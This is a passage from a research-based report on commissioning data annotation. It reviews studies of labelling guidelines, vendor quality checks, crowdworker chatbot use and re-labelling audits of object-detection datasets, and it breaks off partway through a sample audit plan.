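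*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, supports the point about inconsistency. It draws on interviews with 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry. One interviewee said that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently, so the same type of object was labelled as one class in one image and another class in the next. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than boxes that were two pixels out. When 25 practitioners later voted on the most important annotation issues, consistency came first and pixel precision got no votes. The two studies' research teams overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

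Heyn and colleagues also found that some requirements are vague before they reach a vendor. One engineer's customers asked for a system that would never miss a pedestrian, and he had to turn that into achievable requirements for each component. Another interviewee didn't know whether annotators should guess in doubtful cases or mark them as unclear. The answer depends on how much a wrong label harms the model compared with a missing one, which only the buyer can judge.

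### What happens between the buyer and the annotator

Annotators can't make that judgement if they don't know what the labels are for. A machine-learning expert told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what they were training. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars, along with ten managers and twelve people who used labelled data. The annotators' initial training focused on the software and covered little about how an AI system would use their work. When a project was urgent, vendors sometimes skipped project-specific training, and newcomers learned by sitting next to a colleague.

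Some annotators worked out the purpose for themselves, but that didn't necessarily help. One team labelled roadside grass, and the client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel. The original guideline didn't mention this distinction, and it was hard to see in some of the images. One annotator objected that the car would keep at least 30 centimetres from any object it detected, so the difference could not matter behind a fence. The objection was dismissed as laziness. The annotator may have been wrong, since the client could have had another use for the labels, but the exchange was a chance to explain the rule or drop it.

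As in the street project, a vendor's reviewers can't enforce a rule that was never written down, however many checks they make. At the firms Wang and colleagues describe, reviewers, one for every four or five annotators, checked every label. A senior reviewer then checked a random sample, and a project manager made a final check. Accuracy after these checks was usually about 98%.

Daily targets also discouraged questions. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Rejected work came back the next day and did not count towards the new day's target, so annotators used their own time to fix mistakes caused by vague instructions. Their comments rarely got past the team leaders.

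*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports similar pressures, which one of the researchers observed over about 160 hours at two annotation centres in India run under the same company. In one project, annotators compared product listings to decide whether they described the same item. If a reviewer changed an answer, the original annotator got an error on their record. When one annotator and her colleagues could not tell whether a listing was for a film or a video game, a colleague told her to skip it, because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture.

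Skipping difficult items protects the annotator's score, but it removes the items for which the buyer most needs human judgement. It can also inflate the reported accuracy. Under the street project's specification, annotators therefore give a reason with every "unclear" and aren't penalised for using it. The buyer should still watch how often each person answers "unclear", since annotators could also use it to work faster without risking an error.

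Clients set targets in a way that made careful work harder. Before starting a new task, a team would time itself on sample items to work out a realistic pace. In one project the team managed 50 items an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70. Even 50 was probably too high for a full day, because the test lasted only about an hour and did not account for fatigue.

During the visits, annotators constantly turned their screens towards their neighbours to ask for advice. In a project that checked bills for shops without cashiers, three or four people worked together on one difficult case, each following a different child through the shop. Asking a colleague can improve an answer, but it means that labels from people at the same centre are not independent, which is a problem for the statistics in the previous section.

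Most of the twelve buyers that Wang and colleagues interviewed had no direct contact with the annotators and knew little about how they were trained or did the work. Only two thought contact was unnecessary. Just one of the twelve worked for a company that regularly told annotators how their labels had improved its model.

These workplace studies are better evidence than a manager's description of an official process, especially where a researcher watched the work. But they cover a few firms in one country, and neither measured whether better communication made the labels more accurate.

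### Short rules or complete rules

If a buyer writes every rule down, the guidelines become too long for people to keep in mind while labelling. An annotation specialist complained to Saeeda and colleagues about 140-page guidelines. A data scientist in the same interviews called it contradictory to want guidelines that are concise and also cover every detail. Even long guidelines may be incomplete, because each new rule can expose further exceptions, and nobody can write a rule for a situation they haven't imagined.

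The annotation specialist's firm often simplifies its clients' guidelines. This helps annotators, but it can also change the rules. If a vendor shortens "a person sitting on a bicycle is a cyclist" to "person with bike: cyclist", it repeats the street project's mistake. The buyer should therefore approve the short version too.

One way around the dilemma is to keep the full document for reference and show annotators only the most common rules. AWS's *Create instruction pages*, part of the help for Amazon's labelling software, describes short instructions that appear on the same page as the task. AWS closed this software to new customers in July 2026, but the layout could work in any labelling tool. The approach depends on annotators recognising when a case is unusual enough to look up, and someone who is sure that a person pushing a bicycle is a cyclist won't open the full document.

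Another approach is to ask annotators simpler questions. Saeeda and colleagues recommend "atomic" labels. In the street project, annotators could box every person and record whether that person is riding a bicycle, pushing one or doing neither. The buyer's software would then use these answers to label each person "pedestrian" or "cyclist". If the buyer later changed its mind about people pushing bicycles, it could change one line of code without having the images relabeled. If the extra question added one second to each of two million boxes, it would take about 556 more hours and cost roughly $5,600 at $10 an hour. The method only works for distinctions the buyer thought to record, so the buyer would still have to decide how to label the man on the scooter.

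Other recommendations are for working with rules that will change. The study makes 19 in all, grouped into legal and ethical compliance, better guidelines, and quality checks. The practical ones include reusable templates, trial runs with annotators, a record of which version of the rules each batch followed, and bonuses for quality so that people don't rush edge cases. The recommendations come from experienced people, but the study did not test them.

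Contracts also need to allow for frequent changes. A carmaker's employee told Heyn and colleagues that purchasing managers would like to send a blueprint to five vendors and pick the cheapest, but that this is impossible with machine learning. The employee's company chose suppliers with whom it could adapt the work without starting a commercial negotiation each time. But a loosely defined contract makes it harder for the buyer to reject poor work or for the vendor to refuse unpaid changes. Fixed acceptance criteria for each version, with an agreed price for relabelling, would protect both sides.

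Whatever the format, the buyer can look for difficult cases before paying for production. Klie and colleagues recommend filling a pilot with as many difficult items as possible. In the street project, that would mean choosing images in which a bicycle overlaps a person instead of drawing 500 at random. Klie and colleagues also advise repeating the pilot with the people who will do the work, because experts may fill gaps in the rules from their own knowledge without noticing.

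In Klie and colleagues' survey, only 22% of the papers that used human annotators mentioned a pilot, 18% mentioned training annotators and 10% mentioned revising the labels or guidelines. The survey rated quality management as subpar in 30% of these papers. Some teams may have done more than they wrote down, and these were research datasets, so the figures are weak evidence about commercial vendors. Klie and colleagues also note that few studies have measured how much any of these practices improves the labels.

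## Experiments on labelling instructions, vendor choice and vendor quality checks

A team led by researchers at the German Cancer Research Center tested whether better instructions produce better labels, as the interviewees in the car industry believed. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues gave separate groups of annotators different instructions for the same images. In *Quality Assured* (2024), they measured how much the vendors' own reviewers improved the results.

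### The surgical images and the three sets of instructions

The images are frames from videos of keyhole surgery, and annotators had to outline every surgical instrument. This takes no medical training, but some of the rules are easy to get wrong. An instrument is a long, rigid object that someone places inside the patient and handles from outside. A needle doesn't count, because the surgeon holds it with another instrument. A hole in an instrument counts as part of it, except when the camera is inside a trocar, the transparent tube through which surgeons pass their other tools. An annotator who doesn't know this exception could mark most of the frame as an instrument.

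The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions, all as slides:

| Version | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | Basic definitions and common cases |
| Long text | 10 slides, 446 words | Adds counter-examples and unusual cases, including needles and the trocar exception |
| Long text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | Adds captioned frames showing what to outline and what to leave out |

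Four annotation companies and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, each labelled the same 234 frames four times under each version of the labelling instructions, producing 14,040 labelled images. The 864 annotators (156 company employees and 708 crowdworkers) each saw only one version.

The researchers compared the results with trusted outlines. They used the Dice coefficient to measure how well the areas overlapped, and they counted severe errors, where the overlap for an instrument was zero, for example because the annotator had missed it.

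### Longer text and pictures

Longer text alone brought no statistically significant improvement. Severe errors rose by 0.4% at the median provider, but the results ranged from 31.7% fewer to 14.8% more. Each provider had only 13 annotators on each version, so some of this spread may reflect differences between the annotators assigned. The experiment is good evidence against a large, dependable gain from longer text, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for some providers.

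Compared with long text, pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by a median of 33.9% (range 13.6% to 52.3%). In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between images and annotators, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times those under minimal text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of images had a severe error under minimal text, this reduction in odds would lower the share to about 8.5%. The raw figures in the 2024 paper show a smaller drop at the four companies, from an average of about 20% of images to about 12%.

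The pictures helped annotators know what to outline, but made no significant difference to how precisely they outlined an instrument once they had found it. They helped mainly on difficult images, such as dark frames or frames with crossing instruments. The researchers had picked almost half the frames by hand, mostly for their difficulty, so the average gain in an ordinary delivery would probably be smaller.

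Besides pictures, the illustrated version had more than twice as many words as the long text, mostly in captions. A caption explaining that a bandage is not an instrument may help by itself. All providers also worked through the versions in the same order, at least ten days apart. The annotators were new each time, but their managers could have learned from earlier rounds. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because results were no better overall in the second round than in the first.

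Before the experiment, Rädsch and colleagues surveyed professional annotators at five companies and kept 298 of the 363 responses after removing careless ones. Annotators chose unclear instructions most often as a cause of problems in their colleagues' daily work, ahead of trouble concentrating (50%) and poor images or other input data (45%). They expected both longer descriptions and pictures to help, but the experiment confirmed this only for pictures.

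The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Survey respondents were asked whether longer descriptions improved colleagues' understanding, and someone can understand a task better without drawing different outlines. Respondents were also told in the survey's introduction that their answers would help improve labelling instructions, which may have encouraged them to blame the instructions.

### Annotation companies and Mechanical Turk

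The choice of provider mattered even more than the pictures. In the 2022 study, a company annotator's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of an MTurk worker under the same conditions. In the 2024 study, about 20% of the MTurk images were spam, defined as deliberately poor work done to collect the payment, while the companies delivered none.

The companies were also cheaper than MTurk, even though their prices included a review of every image. They charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same work cost on MTurk, with a median saving of 61.1%.

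The spam got through even though the researchers had accepted only crowdworkers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%. Such a record may mean little if customers approve nearly everything. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers on Prolific, a rival platform, approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions in a large sample.

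The company staff had more practice than the crowdworkers, because a company annotator outlined 72 images and a crowdworker only four. The two groups also used different software. The researchers had chosen companies with a good record on large projects, whose staff worked in countries with low labour costs. The results are a fair guide to hiring an established vendor instead of posting a job on MTurk, but a buyer can't assume that every vendor will do as well.

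The company understand.ai supplied the annotations, paid for part of the research and had employed Rädsch. An annotation business would have more reason to welcome the finding that companies do better than crowds than the 2024 paper's findings about vendors' reviewers.

### What the vendors' reviewers added

Buyers rarely see what a vendor's reviewers changed, but in the 2024 study the labelling software saved a copy of each image before review. The study covers 57,648 outlined images, 924 annotators and 34 reviewers. The reviewers opened every image, corrected whatever they thought was wrong and sent the image on.

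The study's comparison of instructions seems to reuse the 2022 annotations, since the frames, number of repetitions and 708 crowdworkers all match. It adds the reviewed versions and a further round of labelling. The finding about pictures therefore comes from one experiment, which nobody appears to have repeated with other vendors or another kind of image.

With the two longer versions of the instructions, internal quality assurance left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. It brought no substantial improvement with the minimal text instructions either. Rädsch and colleagues conclude that buyers should improve their instructions before paying for quality checks.

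But the median is a poor measure of a reviewer's work. It describes the image in the middle of the ranking, and that image was already well outlined. A reviewer could repair most of the worst images and hardly move it. The paper's supplement gives the share of images with severe errors before and after review, which is more informative:

| | Minimal text | Long text | Long text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
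| Company 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| Company 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| Company 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| Company 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

At Companies 1 and 4, the reviewers made almost no difference. At Companies 2 and 3, they removed about a third of the severe errors made with long text instructions, about the same reduction as pictures produced at the median provider. The supplement also reports a score for how closely the edges of the outlines match. With long text instructions at Company 2, the median score stayed at 0.99, but the 25th percentile rose from 0.66 to 0.92.

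The advice to start with the instructions still holds for a buyer with a thin specification, because at all four companies, instructions with pictures and no review led to fewer severe errors than minimal text with review. The choice is less clear for a buyer who already has a detailed written specification, because at Companies 2 and 3, long text with review did about as well as instructions with pictures and no review.

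With the minimal-text instructions, reviewers at Company 2 made the work worse, so they must have replaced some correct outlines with wrong ones. They had the same seven slides as the annotators and no better source for the missing rules. How much reviewers change is also a poor indicator of quality. Reviewers at Company 1 altered about one image in three without reducing severe errors under either longer version of the instructions, while those at Company 4, which had the best results, altered about one in ten.

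In a further round, annotators labelled 4,050 frames using the illustrated instructions. Reviewers were more likely to improve an image's labels if the instruments were underexposed, crossed each other or were partly hidden. A vendor could therefore make better use of its reviewers by sending them difficult images first.

Several features of the design limit what a buyer can conclude about reviewing in general:

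- The researchers deliberately left the vendors' questions about the instructions unanswered, so that no company gained an advantage. On a project where the buyer does answer, a reviewer can spot a doubtful case and get a ruling on it. The study therefore probably understates what reviewers can contribute, and perhaps what long text can.
- Annotators knew that somebody would check their work. The study measured what the reviewers' corrections added, but not whether the prospect of a review made people more careful or less.
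- All the reviewers worked for the vendors. An external audit by a buyer who knows what the data is for could catch different mistakes.
- The task was fairly simple and had trusted answers. The researchers could illustrate the difficult cases because they already knew them. In the street project, a picture of someone pushing a bicycle would have helped only if the buyer had thought to include it.

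To find out what its vendor's reviewers add, a buyer can ask for the labels from before and after review on a few hundred difficult items and audit both sets. The cost of the review also matters, but the study does not report it separately.

### The argument for checking earlier

In projects where software proposes labels and people correct them, a buyer can add an automatic check before the annotators start, after they finish or after the reviewers finish. Kothari, Thoppanahalli Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), who work at the data vendor Centific, argue for doing more checks at the start in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines*.

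Their case rests on an analogy with software development, where fixing a fault usually costs more the later someone finds it. They back it with a simple model:

final error rate = e × (1 − a) × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Here e is the error rate of the software's proposals, and a, r and c are the shares of errors that the annotators, the reviewers and the extra check catch. Suppose the software proposes 100,000 boxes and gets 15% of them wrong. Annotators catch 60% of the errors that reach them, and reviewers and the extra check each catch half. If the check comes first, it catches 7,500 errors, and 1,500 remain after the annotators and reviewers. If the check comes last, the annotators and reviewers leave 3,000 errors and the check catches half of them, which also leaves 1,500.

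If the check is equally good at every stage, its timing affects only the cost. An early check can spare annotators and reviewers from working on bad proposals, but someone or something still has to produce the right label. False alarms can also use up the saving. If the early check flagged 10% of the 85,000 correct boxes, it would send 8,500 of them for needless rework, more than the number of errors it caught.

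Kothari and colleagues ran no experiment, and the costs they give for different arrangements are only illustrative. They accept that the best objection to their position is the lack of evidence. They surveyed 47 papers on annotation quality and found the timing of the checks in only two.

They also reply to the 2024 study, correctly saying that it tested whether to add reviewers, not when to check. Its surgical task had no machine proposals for an early check to examine. But their model tracks only the software's errors, so it leaves out two things that happened in the experiment. Annotators added their own mistakes, and reviewers at Company 2 made labels worse. A picture that prevents a misunderstanding acts earlier than any of their three checks, and it is the only early measure here with experimental support.

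### Instructions, pay and expertise in text work

Research on text gives some support to the surgical experiment's finding about longer instructions. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a definition of hate speech did not make annotators agree more often, and another study in which more detailed guidelines changed people's labels without necessarily improving them. These results don't settle the question for text, because none of the earlier studies varied the definition while keeping the texts, software and annotators the same. They also offer no clear counterpart to the gain from pictures.

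*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why reviewers in the surgical study achieved so little. In this controlled experiment, researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They told participants that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the written rules to spot an error, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

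Kothari and colleagues had to assume miss rates like these, which this experiment measured. If an annotator and a reviewer each missed errors as often as these participants did, and independently of each other, about 3% of the swapped digits (0.18 × 0.18) and 48% of the rule errors (0.69 × 0.69) would get past both. Only four of the seven tables used for scoring contained an error, so the rate for each kind of error is based on very few tables. The pattern still matches the surgical study, where a second person with the same instructions often left misunderstandings uncorrected.

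Beck and colleagues also tested a bonus. They told half the participants that the most accurate 10% would earn an extra £0.75 on top of £1.95. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Earlier experiments on performance bonuses had mixed results, and higher fixed pay has not reliably improved labels. Bonuses can work only if people could do better by trying harder, and many participants may already have been trying hard. Most also had little hope of reaching the top 10%, so the result doesn't show that a vendor would ignore a contract that rewards quality.

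The form of the review made a small difference. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer correct figures but missed more errors, so overall accuracy was about the same. For safety-relevant data, however, a missed error may matter far more than a needless correction, so a buyer should count the two separately. People who were sceptical about AI caught more errors than those who liked it, although the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

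Text studies are consistent with the surgical-image results on the choice of annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 American crowdworkers to repeat text-coding tasks from published research. The crowdworkers agreed with the original human coders less often than language models did. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, and the study did not include annotation companies.

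Evidence on preference data is thinner. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a paper on how researchers score model answers, notes that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best human annotations can then improve them. This supports paying for expertise, but the claim is an interpretation of earlier research. There seem to be no controlled experiments that give experts and general annotators the same preference task under different instructions.

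### Annotators who use AI themselves

Annotators can now hand text work to a chatbot, a risk that hardly existed when the crowdworkers outlined the surgical instruments. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prevent this by randomly assigning 720 Prolific workers to nine combinations of requests and obstacles. An estimated 27.6% of workers used AI when there was no request or obstacle, compared with 15.9% when they were asked directly not to use it and the text was shown as an image, which made copying harder.

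Preventing AI use did not always give the buyer better work. Summaries that looked machine-written kept more of the essential keywords than those that looked human (40% against 31%), but they were much more alike. Among the summaries that looked human, those written after a direct request to avoid AI kept fewer keywords. Buyers who only need accurate summaries might accept AI use, but those paying for human judgement or variety would not get what they ordered.

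Newer estimates of AI use differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and MTurk in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copied questions and pasted answers. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Each group had only about 50 people, and they couldn't confirm who had used AI, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The result agrees with the surgical study's warning about MTurk.

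When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another MTurk group, suspected AI use was lower, at least 27.5%. But 29.4% of people gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or something unrelated to it. Disabling copying and pasting stopped some people from using a chatbot but gave them no reason to do the work properly.

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who used workers' ChatGPT histories instead of inferring ChatGPT use from the text. They matched the histories of 408 Prolific workers, all regular users who had donated their data, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of submissions. That share did not detectably rise over more than three years.

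The 1% figure is consistent with the estimate of about 30% for summaries, because it covers more than 127,000 studies of every kind, whereas summarising a difficult abstract is an obvious job for a chatbot. The 1% may also be too low, because most of the donors used other AI services that the researchers could not see.

For preference data, the kind of answer annotators get help with matters more than the average rate of assistance. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector examines only open-ended answers. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better gives the buyer the chatbot's preference. If several annotators do this, they also share the chatbot's mistakes, and their high agreement would hide those mistakes.

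A ban on AI use has little effect if nobody enforces it. In all 60 cases where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the customer had made a decision on payment, the worker was paid. But 5% of workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and without those workers the overall rate of AI use would have been 0.4%. Screening workers across many tasks should therefore work better than inspecting single answers, but a buyer can do this only if the vendor supplies a stable identifier for each annotator.

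None of these studies observed a vendor's employees or the lawyers and doctors who work on short contracts. Vendors with shared offices can supervise their staff, as the companies in the surgical study did, but experts who write rubrics at home are harder to supervise. A chatbot is also most tempting for long, well-paid writing like theirs. Among the Prolific workers, assistance was more common on tasks that paid more and took longer.

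## Audits that re-label image datasets

A buyer can audit a finished delivery by having some of its images labelled again and comparing the two sets of labels. The comparison can reveal missing boxes, misplaced boxes, boxes with the wrong class and, occasionally, boxes around nothing.

An audit that samples existing bounding boxes can't find objects that annotators missed, so auditors have to check for those separately by searching whole images. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) explain this in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, a study of missing pedestrians in driving images.

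### Four public datasets labelled again

The same group's larger audit, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covers four datasets that researchers use to train and test object detectors, the models that find and name objects in images. COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday scenes, while Cityscapes and KITTI contain street scenes recorded from cars. The researchers bought 5,000 hours of work from a crowdsourcing firm in India and divided the task into stages:

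1. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class with a point. Each saw the earlier points and added any that were missing. The instructions told them to mark doubtful objects too.
2. One annotator drew a tight box around each marked object, and another checked or corrected it.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". The researchers kept the votes as shares, so an object could be 80% van and 20% car.
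4. Experts removed duplicate boxes, and the researchers adjusted the votes for bias.

For the Cityscapes training images, annotators saw the original boxes and only added objects. Experts then searched 500 or 600 images per dataset for every visible object to estimate how many objects each set of labels still missed.

| Dataset | Original objects | Objects after re-labelling | Change | Visible objects missing before | Visible objects missing after |
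|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |

Even this careful procedure missed 4% to 12% of visible objects, and some of those had a box in the original data. When the researchers reviewed the boxes that only the original annotators had drawn, they accepted 53% on Cityscapes, about two-thirds on COCO and about 95% on Pascal VOC. Adding the accepted boxes lowered the miss rate on COCO from 6.1% to 3.6%. A buyer therefore can't assume a vendor's box is wrong just because the auditors have no matching one.

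The comparison found wrong classes on only 0.1% to 2.6% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only pairs of boxes with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7. But when an expert checked 200 original labels from each dataset, only one to six in each (0.5% to 3%) were certainly wrong.

In an earlier clean-up of Pascal VOC, the company Hasty.ai added 3,215 overlooked objects, corrected the position of 53 boxes and changed 13 class labels, according to *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026). Penquitt and colleagues counted 2,210 misplaced boxes in the same dataset, so the count depends on how strictly auditors judge position.

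### How the definition changes the count

The original annotators had never tried to label many of the added objects. KITTI has "don't care" regions, where its creators deliberately left objects unlabelled. COCO allows a single box around a crowd, whereas the new annotators boxed every visible object, including each book on a shelf. The number of labelled carrots in COCO rose from 371 to 2,039.

Penquitt and colleagues therefore counted errors in two ways. The broad count includes objects of any size if at least 50% of the adjusted vote supports the class. The strict count requires a height of at least 40 pixels and 80% of the vote. Each cell below gives the broad count, then the strict count, as percentages of the original labels.

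| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1% → 7.3% | 21.0% → 9.5% | 0.7% → 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% → 2.4% | 18.1% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 1.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% → 2.4% | 7.0% → 4.1% | 0.2% → 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% → 3.6% | 3.8% → 2.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |

The researchers conclude that missing objects are the main source of error, and the broad count supports this. On the strict count, however, misplaced boxes outnumber missing objects on every dataset except Cityscapes. Some of these boxes may follow a different convention. Sieberichs and colleagues note that a KITTI box may show where annotators expected the whole object to be, including the hidden part. Other errors counted as misplaced boxes are really missing objects that overlap a neighbour's box.

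COCO's 44.1% also seems to contradict the 13.1% in the earlier table. The figures differ partly because 44.1% is a share of the original labels, while 13.1% is a share of all visible objects. But the 16,219 missing objects would still be about 31% of the original and missing objects combined. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image and the re-labelled data has 10.3, so the experts presumably didn't count every object.

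KITTI's fall from 57.4% to 2.4% comes entirely from the limits on size and votes, since both figures include the "don't care" regions. The paper's detailed counts make it possible to leave those regions out:

| Missing objects on KITTI | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any height, at least 50% of the vote | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| At least 25 pixels, at least 50% of the vote | 4,530 (11.4%) | 1,865 (4.7%) |
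| At least 40 pixels, at least 80% of the vote | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

Suppose a vendor had delivered KITTI under a contract that allowed 5% missing objects. Using the same audit, the buyer could demand a complete rework because 57.4% were missing, and the vendor could reply that the true figure was 1.0%. KITTI's guidelines set a minimum height of 25 pixels, so the fairest figure is probably 4.7%, which would just meet the contract's limit.

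The two sides disagree about what the buyer ordered, so more checking can't settle this dispute. The contract has to specify the minimum object size, the excluded regions, how to label crowds and what to do with doubtful objects. It also has to define what the percentage is a share of. If a vendor labels 200 of 300 people, the 100 missing people are 33% of all the people but 50% of the delivered labels. A buyer who later decides that small or excluded objects matter is changing the specification and should expect to pay for the extra work.

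### Bias towards a suggested label

In the third stage of the audit, annotators saw a suggested class for each object and could accept it with one click. To measure the suggestion's influence, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 annotators to label 1,000 objects from each dataset without a suggestion, and did the same for each group of COCO classes. For kitchen objects in COCO, average support for the suggested class was 90% with the suggestion and 73% without it. On Pascal VOC, the figures were about 92% and 85%. On KITTI, the suggestion did not raise support. The effect seems largest for classes that look alike, such as cups and bowls.

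The correction for kitchen objects multiplies the votes for the suggested class by 0.3 and then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%. If ten annotators accept "cup" and one chooses "bowl", the share for "cup" falls from 91% to 75% (3 ÷ (3 + 1)). The correction removed a little over half of the average bias. But if all 11 accept the suggestion, its share stays at 100%, so the method can't correct a mistake that everyone accepted. Asking without a suggestion avoids the problem but took about twice as long, which is manageable for an audit sample but a lot of extra work for a whole dataset.

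People also tend to accept suggested boxes. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) cites experiments in which crowdworkers approved boxes with an IoU below 0.5. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), annotators who were shown a model's uncertainty about each box edited the low-uncertainty boxes less often than annotators who weren't. That saves time if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but otherwise it leaves errors in the labels.

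*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that annotators in a video project accepted only 24% of suggested segments unchanged. They deleted none, however, so the suggestions may still have shaped the result. A buyer's auditor who sees the vendor's label is likely to be too lenient, because that label is also a suggestion.

### What missing labels do to test scores

Buyers also use labelled images to test models. If a detector finds a person the annotators missed, the test counts this as a false alarm. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against both the old and new labels using average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

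On COCO, all six scores fell with the new labels, and the best went from 56.9 to 52.1. Only two pairs of neighbours swapped places in the ranking. The ranking was not stable on KITTI, although the researchers describe rankings as "largely stable" across the datasets. There, Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector without special training on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. RT-DETR, which the researchers had trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3.

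RT-DETR had probably learned to skip what the original annotators skipped. When the researchers trained it on the new labels instead, its score rose by 34.1 points on the new labels and fell by 44.0 on the old ones. Each version of the model did best on the convention it had learned, so these results can't show which labels would produce a safer car. They do show why it is risky to use one vendor's labels for both training and testing. If the vendor overlooks distant pedestrians in both sets, the model can learn to ignore them and still score well.

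### Artificial errors and real ones

Searching whole images for label errors is slow, so several research groups have built software to find them automatically. The software typically compares the labels with a model's predictions and flags disagreements for a reviewer. Researchers often test these tools by deliberately adding errors to good labels, so they know where every error is.

Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, used artificial errors for training as well. They deleted labels, changed classes and added labels for objects that weren't there, and trained a model to spot the damage. They then tried it on real errors in Cityscapes:

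| | Artificial errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 2,975 (96%) | 323 (70%) |
| False alarms | 4,423 | 4,568 |
| Alerts that were correct | 40% | 6.6% |

The number of false alarms was almost the same in both tests. The share of correct alerts fell mainly because the data contained far fewer known errors. The drop from 96% to 70% suggests that real errors were also harder to detect. The artificial errors affected randomly chosen objects above a minimum size, whereas people tend to overlook small or partly hidden objects.

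The list of real errors is incomplete, so some of the "false alarms" were probably real errors. But the researchers compiled the list by reviewing alerts from this tool and one other, so it omits errors that neither tool flagged. The 70% figure may therefore be too high.

Sieberichs and colleagues found the same problem with a method that compares each boxed object with the ten that look most like it and raises an alert if their labels differ. The method worked almost perfectly when 40% of the boxes had a random wrong class, but on a cleaned version of Pascal VOC, its most selective variant raised 1,794 alerts, of which only 39 were real errors. Most studies of error detectors use artificial error rates of 20% to 70%, far above what a buyer should expect from a competent vendor. The Sieberichs method also cannot find missing objects, because it examines only existing boxes.

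In their 2026 audit, Penquitt and colleagues tested how well three published tools detected the real errors they had found. On the broad count, a simpler approach beat all three. It ranks the objects that a detector finds but the labels lack, with the highest confidence first. At its best setting on COCO, it found 51% of the errors, and 38% of its alerts were correct. On the strict count, the published tool MetaDetect beat the simpler approach for three of the four datasets.

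A reviewer who checked every unmatched prediction on COCO would find 98% of the label errors, but would have to look at about 48 alerts for each error found. Automatic tools are therefore useful for deciding which images to check first. A lack of alerts is weak evidence that the labels are complete, since even the best tools missed up to 66% of the label errors in the group's 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians.

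### An audit plan for 10,000 street images

Suppose the street project's vendor delivers 10,000 images containing about 50,000 people. The plan below combines the methods above with ordinary sampling theory. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the results in the example are invented.

The buyer first divides the images into strata. It can use camera records to find dark or wet scenes and an existing detector to find bicycles and crowds. Images in which the vendor drew no boxes form a separate stratum, because an audit that sampled boxes would miss them. The buyer assigns each image to the first stratum in the table that it fits, then draws a random sample from each stratum.

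| Stratum | Images delivered | Images checked | People found | People the vendor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
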